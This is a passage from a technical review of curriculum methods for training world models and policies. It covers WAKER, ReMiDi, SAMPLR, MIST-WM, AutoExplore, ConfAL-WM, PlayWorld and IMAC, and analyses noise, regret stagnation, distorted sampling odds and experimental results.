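A progress score cannot distinguish an environment where learning has finished from one where it hasn't begun. Suppose a fourth environment, D, has learnable dynamics and an error of 0.35 that hasn't fallen yet, perhaps because the exploration policy has never got the robot to stand up there. WAKER-R's rule would give D about 0.1% of the samples, the same as the noisy C. Uniform sampling would raise this to 5%, so it would supply nearly all of D's data. WAKER-M's rule, applied to the same errors, would give D 33% but C 48%.

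Learning can even begin with a rise in the measured error. When the robot first stands up in D, it reaches states where the networks disagree more than they did about a robot lying on the ground. WAKER-R would then give D a negative score just as the data became useful. Scoring the absolute change in error would avoid this, but it would also count random fluctuations as progress.

Bhaskara and Wang's critic has the same weakness in a milder form. If its score were based on the error that D could eventually reach, which is zero, D would score 0.35. But the critic is trained on the error that remains after each update, which in D is still about 0.35, so its score for D would be close to zero. In the grid experiment, the critic's estimate for learnable cells did rise during the first 500 steps or so, while the model's error there was still large, and the estimate fell only as the model improved.

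The critic also treats error as noise when the model is too small to remove it. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an efficient use of a limited network, because it directs exploration to what the network can learn. But an error affects a robot's control the same way whether it comes from a small network or from missing data. A curriculum that ignores environments the network is too small to model saves data but leaves the robot unprepared for them.

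### Did WAKER's tests include noise?

WAKER-M produced more robust policies than WAKER-R on most tasks, but this is weak evidence that noise is not a serious problem for disagreement, because the test domains had little noise. Rigter and colleagues describe no gusts, random forces, faulty sensors or flickering images in the four domains. The exact shape of the terrain and the blocks that appear are random, but neither changes during an episode unless the robot moves a block.

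Some unpredictability remains on terrain. In the block domains, an overhead camera shows the agent the arena's layout, but on terrain the robot can't predict the ground outside the camera's view until it gets there. Steep ground varies more than gentle ground, so it probably has more of this uncertainty, and WAKER-M favored it. The error on steep ground is not only noise, though, because the dynamics there are also harder to learn, and more data from steep ground improved the policies.

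The tests included no environment like C, so WAKER-R could not benefit from ignoring noise. The tests therefore don't show which version would do better in a family with one very noisy environment.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Curricula that use the true regret can get stuck too. In the two identical-looking T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues, regret cannot fall below 1, so a curriculum that always selects the highest regret ends up drawing each of them half the time and never draws an ordinary maze. The agent has nothing left to learn in the T-mazes, so it stops learning, which Beukman and colleagues call regret stagnation.

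The remedy is to train in rounds. The first round is ordinary minimax-regret training, which settles on the T-mazes. The second round removes those levels from the pool and searches the rest for the highest regret. The policy must keep its behavior in any situation that could arise in the T-mazes, but it can change it elsewhere. Further rounds repeat this process until every level has been covered. The result is a Bayesian level-perfect minimax-regret policy.

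Beukman and colleagues prove that each round leaves regret unchanged on the levels from earlier rounds and never increases the largest regret on the remaining ones. So the final policy still satisfies the original minimax-regret criterion. The guarantee is weaker when levels look alike at first. If an ordinary maze began with the same corridor as the T-mazes, the policy would have to walk that corridor as it does in the T-mazes, even if another route were better.

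Beukman and colleagues' algorithm, ReMiDi, trains a new policy and a new level-choosing adversary in each round. An earlier policy chooses the actions as long as the agent's history could have come from an earlier round's levels, and the new policy chooses them after that. In experiments with high irreducible regret, ReMiDi kept learning after standard regret-based training had stalled, and it performed significantly better. They present it as a proof of concept. Continuing until every level has been included would be infeasible in a large family, and the algorithm also needs information about which histories are possible in which levels.

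Minimax model error can stall in the same way, although the cause is not pure chance. A shared world model cannot get its error below 0.5 in both T-mazes, so any model with an error of 0.5 there and less than 0.5 elsewhere satisfies the criterion, even if its other errors could be much smaller. A similar remedy would be to set the T-mazes aside once their error stops falling, then minimize the largest error among the remaining environments. WAKER-R does this only loosely, by moving its sampling elsewhere, and it could set D aside by mistake.

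### Curricula that distort the odds

Choosing environments by difficulty also changes how often the learner trains on each one, and it may learn those frequencies instead of the real ones. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, where the ice is hard to see. A curriculum that favors difficult roads will include far more ice than the car would meet in reality, so the car may learn to drive slowly in all weather.

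A small distortion can be enough to cause this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving fast earns 10 on a dry road and −50 on ice, while driving slowly earns 6 on either. If 5% of roads are icy, driving fast earns an average of 7 and is the better choice. Driving slowly becomes better once more than 6.7% of the training roads are icy, and at 50% ice, driving fast averages −20.

The distortion does no harm if the car can tell which kind of road it is on. Jiang and colleagues show this by writing out the value of a policy π after a history τ, with P̄ for probabilities in the real world:

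$$\bar{V}(\pi \mid \tau) = \sum_\theta \bar{P}(\theta \mid \tau)\, V(\pi \mid \tau, \theta), \qquad \bar{P}(\theta \mid \tau) \propto \bar{P}(\theta)\, P(\tau \mid \theta)$$

If the history fits only one θ, that θ has probability 1 however often it appeared in training, so the curriculum cannot bias the decision as long as it sometimes includes every environment that occurs in reality. If the history fits several values of θ, their probabilities also depend on how often each appeared in training. A curriculum can therefore safely favor visibly steep terrain, but favoring hidden ice can bias the decision.

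The simplest correction is to sample ice at its real frequency instead of letting the curriculum control it. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It works well when the hidden factor affects only the final reward, as in a choice between two doors. With ice, however, the car would get little practice on slippery roads and might never learn to handle them.

Their method, SAMPLR, extends robust PLR. The curriculum can still choose icy roads, but the car does not learn directly from what happens on them. At each step, SAMPLR computes how likely each road state is, given the car's history and the real frequency of ice, and samples a state from those probabilities. The simulator then computes the result of the car's action in that state, and the policy learns from this fictitious transition. If the history contains no clue about ice, 95% of these transitions involve a dry road, even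 when the curriculum has chosen an icy one. Once the wheels have slipped, ice is nearly certain, so nearly all the transitions involve an icy road.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for these corrected transitions is also optimal under the real frequencies, for every history that occurs in training. In tests on two domains, SAMPLR learned robust policies where robust PLR failed because of the distortion. The method requires the real frequencies and a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

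Minimax regret also requires deciding what counts as chance. If icy and dry roads are separate environments, their frequencies don't affect minimax regret. The largest regret from driving slowly is 4, on dry roads, and the largest from driving fast is 56, on ice, so minimax regret favors driving slowly however rare ice is. If ice is instead a random event within a single environment, driving fast is the best policy and driving slowly has a regret of 1. Treating ice as a random event suits a trainer who knows how common it will be. Otherwise, separate environments are more suitable.

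WAKER's world model can be distorted in the same way because it trains on whatever data the curriculum collects. If half of that data came from icy roads and the car had no way to see the ice, the model would predict slipping about half the time instead of 5% of the time. Every policy trained in the model would learn from those wrong odds, whatever its task. If the real frequencies are known, a trainer could weight each stored trajectory by its real frequency divided by its frequency in the data, which is 0.1 for icy roads and 1.9 for dry ones. This would correct the odds and keep all the examples of ice, but it would also reduce the influence of the data that the curriculum had prioritized.

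## Environments that cannot be set by parameters

All of WAKER's experiments used simulators that could start an episode at any value of θ. A laboratory robot has no setting for the friction of its table or the weight of a cup, and a video dataset contains only what people happened to record. A program can still choose tasks from a list, instructions for a robot, recordings to train on, or moments from which to start an imagined rollout. Some of these choices determine what data the world model gets, while others determine only where the policy practices inside a fixed world model.

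### A list of tasks

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* presents MIST-WM, a system that chooses among robot tasks such as opening a drawer or stacking cubes. The agent first explores every task's environment. It then repeatedly collects more data for the task *T* with the highest score, which the main text defines as

$$C_T(D) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\Big[\text{Disagreement}(s,a) - \log p(r \mid s,a)\Big]$$

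*D* is the data stored for that task. The first term is the variance among the ensemble's predictions. The second is the reward predictor's loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the reward the agent received. MIST-WM is therefore not reward-free. It can favor a task whose movements the model predicts well but whose reward it predicts badly. WAKER cannot detect bad reward predictions.

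The reward term also brings back the problem of noise. Disagreement can approach zero on a random outcome, but the expected log loss cannot fall below the entropy of the reward. If a task gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, the loss stays at about 0.69 however much data the agent collects. The two terms are also on different scales. If disagreement is a few thousandths and the reward losses differ by tenths, the reward term will determine nearly every choice.

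The paper's appendix instead describes the scheduler that resembles WAKER's, which scores tasks from 0 to 1 by disagreement alone. It makes 30% of its choices at random and samples the rest from a Boltzmann distribution with a temperature of 0.1, which makes a task scoring 1 about 22,000 times as likely as a task scoring 0. For four tasks with scores of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, the Boltzmann probabilities would be 73%, 27%, 0.5% and almost zero. Apart from the random choices, this is close to always picking the highest-scoring task, unless another task scores nearly as high. The low temperature does not explain why the score has no reward term, so it is unclear whether reward loss influenced the experiments.

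Because its tasks are known, MIST-WM does not have to prepare for every reward, as WAKER does. It learns a mask for each task that keeps the parts of the latent state that help predict the reward and hides the rest from the policy. This avoids spending effort on irrelevant detail, but each new task needs its own mask.

When the researchers replaced the curriculum with a random order of tasks, performance fell more on generalization to new tasks than on single-task learning. The paper shows the sizes of these drops only in bar charts. Its text gives a number only for the full system, which in the generalization tests often reached about 0.9 of the score of an agent with access to the simulator's true state. The smaller drop on single tasks is unsurprising, because the paper elsewhere describes its single-task experiments as running without a curriculum. Because the ablation replaces the whole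 curriculum, it can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of reward loss.

Without a θ to read or set, the agent has to discover hidden properties by acting. MIST-WM trains probing skills, which are behaviors that reveal these properties, such as lifting two identical-looking cubes to find out which is heavier. The researchers tested how well a small network could recover a cube's mass from the latent state. The network explained 96% of the variance in mass with data from MIST-WM, 40% with data from Plan2Explore and 3% with data from random actions. However, the researchers had built ten variants of the scene for this purpose, each changing one factor such as mass or friction, so they were still setting the parameters, by hand instead of through a curriculum.

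### Exploring video games

A game emulator can load a saved starting point, but an agent has to reach most scenes by playing. *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (Savov, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) trained a video world model on gameplay from an agent that pressed buttons at random, first in 200 platform games and then in 50 with matching controls. It then trained an exploration agent, AutoExplore, whose only reward was the world model's uncertainty.

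Their model divides each frame into tokens, picks each token from 1,024 possibilities, and gives a probability to each possibility. The reward for reaching a frame is the average entropy *H* of these distributions over the most uncertain quarter of its tokens:

$$R = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} H(x_i)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted distribution for token *i*, and *S* is that quarter. The formula leaves out the other tokens because most of a frame is unchanging background, which the model predicts with near certainty.

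AutoExplore uses entropy from a single model, and that entropy includes randomness that data cannot remove, such as an enemy's random turns. AutoExplore is therefore more exposed to the noisy-TV problem than Plan2Explore, which uses an ensemble.

The reward led the agent to frames where the model made larger errors. In Super Mario Bros., the model's predictions had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 23.8 decibels on the frames AutoExplore reached, compared with 28.6 and 24.4 on the frames reached by two agents that sought prediction errors in simpler image features. A PSNR three decibels lower means about twice the squared error.

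Savov and colleagues then fine-tuned the world model on each of three games, using 10,000 sessions from either random play or AutoExplore. The table gives image quality, measured in PSNR, for frames the model generated one after another. It also gives the effect of actions, which is how many decibels PSNR falls when a random action replaces the real one. This effect would be zero for a model that ignored the controls.

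| Game | Image quality, random play | Image quality, AutoExplore | Effect of actions, random play | Effect of actions, AutoExplore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Island II | 27.8 | 33.6 | 1.24 | 2.09 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 34.9 | 37.8 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Smurfs | 22.2 | 29.5 | 0.69 | 2.06 |

These are large gains, although random play is a weak baseline. The test sessions came from agents trained on each game's own rewards, which probably got much further than a random player. Some of the improvement in image quality may also come from adapting the image decoder to the newly explored scenes.

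AutoExplore decides how to act within a game but, unlike WAKER, doesn't choose which environment to train on. The researchers picked the three games and trained a separate agent for each. Using the same reward to choose between games would be risky, because a game with a busy moving background could have high entropy on every frame even when more data from another game would help more.

### Dividing a budget among robot tasks

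If the recordings already exist, the designer chooses which of them to train on. In *ConfAL-WM*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted a large video model called EVAC to a two-armed robot that was not in its training data. They had 24,992 videos of 50 tasks, with about 500 scenes per task. They used a quarter of the videos to warm up the model and train a confidence probe, then selected 7,298 of 18,244 others for the final training.

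The probe is a small network that reads the video model's internal features. For each patch of each future frame, it estimates the probability that the prediction error *m* will be below a threshold *c*. The risk is the probability that it won't be:

$$r = 1 - P(m < c)$$

Each task's score is the average risk over all patches and frames of its sample episodes. Riskier tasks get a larger share of the budget, and the system picks episodes at random within each task. WAKER likewise uses a score to guide the choice of environment and makes the remaining choices at random.

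The evidence for WAKER does not compare estimated and actual error for each environment. Liu and colleagues made this comparison using one episode from each of the 50 tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.60, or 0.54 for individual patches. The estimates are therefore good enough to sort tasks roughly, though the probe, unlike ensemble disagreement, had the advantage of training on measured errors from the same collection of tasks. Learning from measured errors also has a drawback, because unpredictable events count as risk however much data the model has seen.

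The next table compares ways of selecting the 7,298 episodes. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. GVL, an existing method, uses a vision-language model to judge a robot's progress on its task.

| Selection | Image accuracy (PSNR) | Scene consistency | Physical plausibility | Match to the arm's true path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (warmed-up model) | 0.645 | 0.905 | 0.554 | 0.144 |
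| Random episodes | 0.597 | 0.852 | 0.355 | 0.152 |
| Episodes with the highest actual error | 0.646 | 0.899 | 0.583 | 0.140 |
| GVL | 0.663 | 0.906 | 0.599 | 0.159 |
| Larger budgets for riskier tasks | 0.675 | 0.920 | 0.592 | 0.165 |

The large margin over random selection is probably inflated. The random result appears to come from a single training run, and it is worse than the warmed-up model on six of the paper's nine measures despite using more episodes. The risk-based method and GVL are each averaged over three runs, and the risk-based method's advantage over GVL is small and does not extend to physical plausibility. In a separate test with a quarter of the budget and much shorter training, risk-based selection beat random selection on all four groups of measures. The results were mixed with larger budgets in that test.

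In a comparison of single runs, selecting the episodes with the highest actual error did worse on eight of nine measures than setting budgets by estimated risk. The two methods also sampled differently, so this doesn't show that estimated risk is a better guide than actual error. The error-based method picked individual episodes from the whole pool, which may have left it with little variety, while the risk-based method sampled at random within every task. Similarly, training only on the most complex arena did badly in WAKER's tests.

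Scoring a task by its average risk over the whole video gave better results on eight of nine measures than using only the riskiest patches, although this too rests on one run per method. The published scores for this comparison are averages over the test episodes and measure only prediction, so they don't show whether the worst-predicted tasks improved or whether policies trained in the model would do better. WAKER also averages disagreement within each environment before looking for the worst environment.

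### A robot that plays

On a physical robot, the natural counterpart of WAKER would be an exploration policy that seeks out whatever the world model is most uncertain about. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) considered this approach ideal in theory but decided against it. They found that the uncertainty of a constantly updated video model can be an unstable reward while a robot is moving. The model needs frequent retraining as data arrives, which adds work, and the changing reward makes the robot's behavior harder to monitor and keep safe.

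They sought diverse behavior instead. A vision-language model takes the camera image and proposes a task, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, and a general-purpose robot policy attempts it. The instructions vary in wording, sometimes oddly, because unfamiliar verbs and descriptions make the policy behave differently. The vision-language model also handles resets, which a simulator would do automatically. If an object has drifted out of the work area, the next instruction is to move it back. The system ran for up to eight hours without supervision and collected 30 hours of play with bowls, toys, blocks and a towel.

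The researchers tested the resulting models on more than 500 clips of robots succeeding and failing. The table shows LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, so lower is better.

| Training data | Success | Missed grasp | Slide | Slip | Deformation | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.086 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
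| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.076 |
| Robot play, 30 hours, with a curriculum | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.093 | 0.072 |

With equal amounts of data, play data reduced the error by only 2% on successful attempts but by 8% to 18% on the other five kinds of event. Demonstrations mostly show success, and models trained on them often predicted that a failing robot would succeed. A policy that trains in such a model can learn to exploit these false successes. In one comparison, fine-tuning a policy in the demonstration-trained model lowered its real success rate, while fine-tuning in PlayWorld's model raised it by up to 65%. Across 18 policies, PlayWorld's predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.88.

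A model trained on diverse data from free play by human operators gave the worst predictions of policy success. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the operators behaving too differently from the policies. The same difficulty arises when WAKER's explorer never visits the states that a task policy will need.

The curriculum in the last row changes the order of training, since all the data has already been collected. It ranks clips by how different they look from successful demonstrations and gradually samples more of the unusual ones. The most familiar of five groups falls from 50% of the samples to 10%, and the two least familiar rise from 5% each to 25% each. This method needs demonstrations of the task but no error estimate. It helped much less than adding more data, and it made missed grasps slightly worse.

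PlayWorld shows that broad data can substantially improve a model without any estimate of the model's uncertainty. It doesn't compare its robot with one that seeks out uncertain interactions, so the researchers' objections to that approach rest on their engineering experience. They also acknowledge that their robot collects many redundant trajectories, and they suggest prioritizing uncertain interactions in future work.

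### Imagined levels

Researchers with only recorded data can still build a curriculum by using the world model itself to generate levels. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) did this with IMAC in *Imagined Autocurricula*. They trained a diffusion model, which generates each frame by gradually removing noise, on a million recorded steps from each of seven Procgen games. They then froze the model and trained agents entirely inside it.

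A level in IMAC is a recorded starting state *s*<sub>0</sub> together with a horizon, the number of steps to imagine from there. Half the time, IMAC draws a random start and a random horizon, between 5 and 22 steps in the experiments. Otherwise it replays a stored level, using prioritized level replay's mixture of high scores and long absences. Write δ<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> for the TD-error at step *t*, with negative values replaced by zero. IMAC adds up these values from each step to the end of the level, with shrinking weights, and the score is the average of the sums:

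$$G_t = \delta_t^+ + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}^+ + \dots + (\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}\,\delta_T^+, \qquad \text{Score} = \frac{G_0 + G_1 + \dots + G_T}{T}$$

IMAC's score resembles positive value loss, except that it discards negative TD-errors before summing rather than after. Suppose the agent's predicted return rises by 0.5 on one step and falls by 0.5 on the next, with no reward and no discounting. Positive value loss is zero because the two errors cancel, but IMAC's score is positive. The score can therefore be used to identify levels where the agent found an opportunity and wasted it. However, every random fluctuation in the value function also raises the score, as if there were something to learn.

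Since the errors don't cancel, long levels tend to score higher. If γλ is 0.95, a 22-step level scores about three times as high as a 5-step level with the same average positive error per step. In the game CoinRun, IMAC began to favor much longer levels after about four million training steps, which Güzel and colleagues interpret as a curriculum moving toward harder problems. The formula's bias toward long levels may have contributed, though it doesn't explain why the change came so late.

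The agents then played real game levels that were not in the recorded data. The table gives average returns over three training runs. The first column is for the best of six methods that learn a policy directly from the recordings, and the second is for IMAC's world model with random levels.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random levels | IMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
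| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

With random levels, the world model performed about as well as the best method without one. Choosing the levels improved performance by another 16% to 41%, so most of IMAC's advantage comes from the curriculum. These gains are large compared with the spread between runs, which was at most 0.22 for IMAC.

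### Data for the model or practice for the policy

IMAC and WAKER both use a score to choose environments. IMAC has the policy practice in the chosen environments and never corrects the model, whereas WAKER collects new data for the model there.

Suppose a world model wrongly generates a gap in a wall with a coin behind it. The agent runs through the gap and earns an unexpected reward, so the TD-errors are positive and IMAC gives the level a high score. IMAC then replays the level, and the policy gets better at running into what is really a solid wall. IMAC collects no new observations that could reveal the mistake. In WAKER, the ensemble's networks might disagree about the gap. The exploration policy would then go there in the real environment, hit the wall and record data that corrects the model. If all the networks predicted the same gap, WAKER would miss the mistake too.

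IMAC's results on real levels suggest that errors of this kind did not outweigh the benefits of its curriculum. IMAC uses several prediction heads to estimate the reward and the end of an episode, and disagreement among them could be a sign of such errors. But the agent trains on their average, and the level score ignores how much they differ.

| System | What it chooses | Basis for the choice | What the choice affects |
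|---|---|---|---|
| WAKER | Environment parameters | Ensemble disagreement | New data for the model |
| MIST-WM | A task from a list | Disagreement, with reward loss in the main text | New data for the model, and the order of policy training |
| AutoExplore | Actions within one game | Entropy of the model's predictions | New data for the model |
| ConfAL-WM | Recordings, through a budget for each task | Predicted risk of error | Which existing data the model trains on |
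| PlayWorld | Instructions for a robot | Variety | New data for the model |
| IMAC | Starting state and horizon | Positive TD-errors | Practice for the policy |

Of these systems, MIST-WM comes closest to choosing both what data to collect and what to practice. Selecting a task determines what new data the model gets and which policy trains next, but MIST-WM uses one score for both decisions. Separate scores for regret and disagreement would be more informative. A level with high regret and low disagreement is a good place to practice. If both are high, the level needs real data first, because the apparent room for improvement may not exist. Collecting that data requires returning to the same situation in the real environment, which a starting state taken from old video does not make possible.
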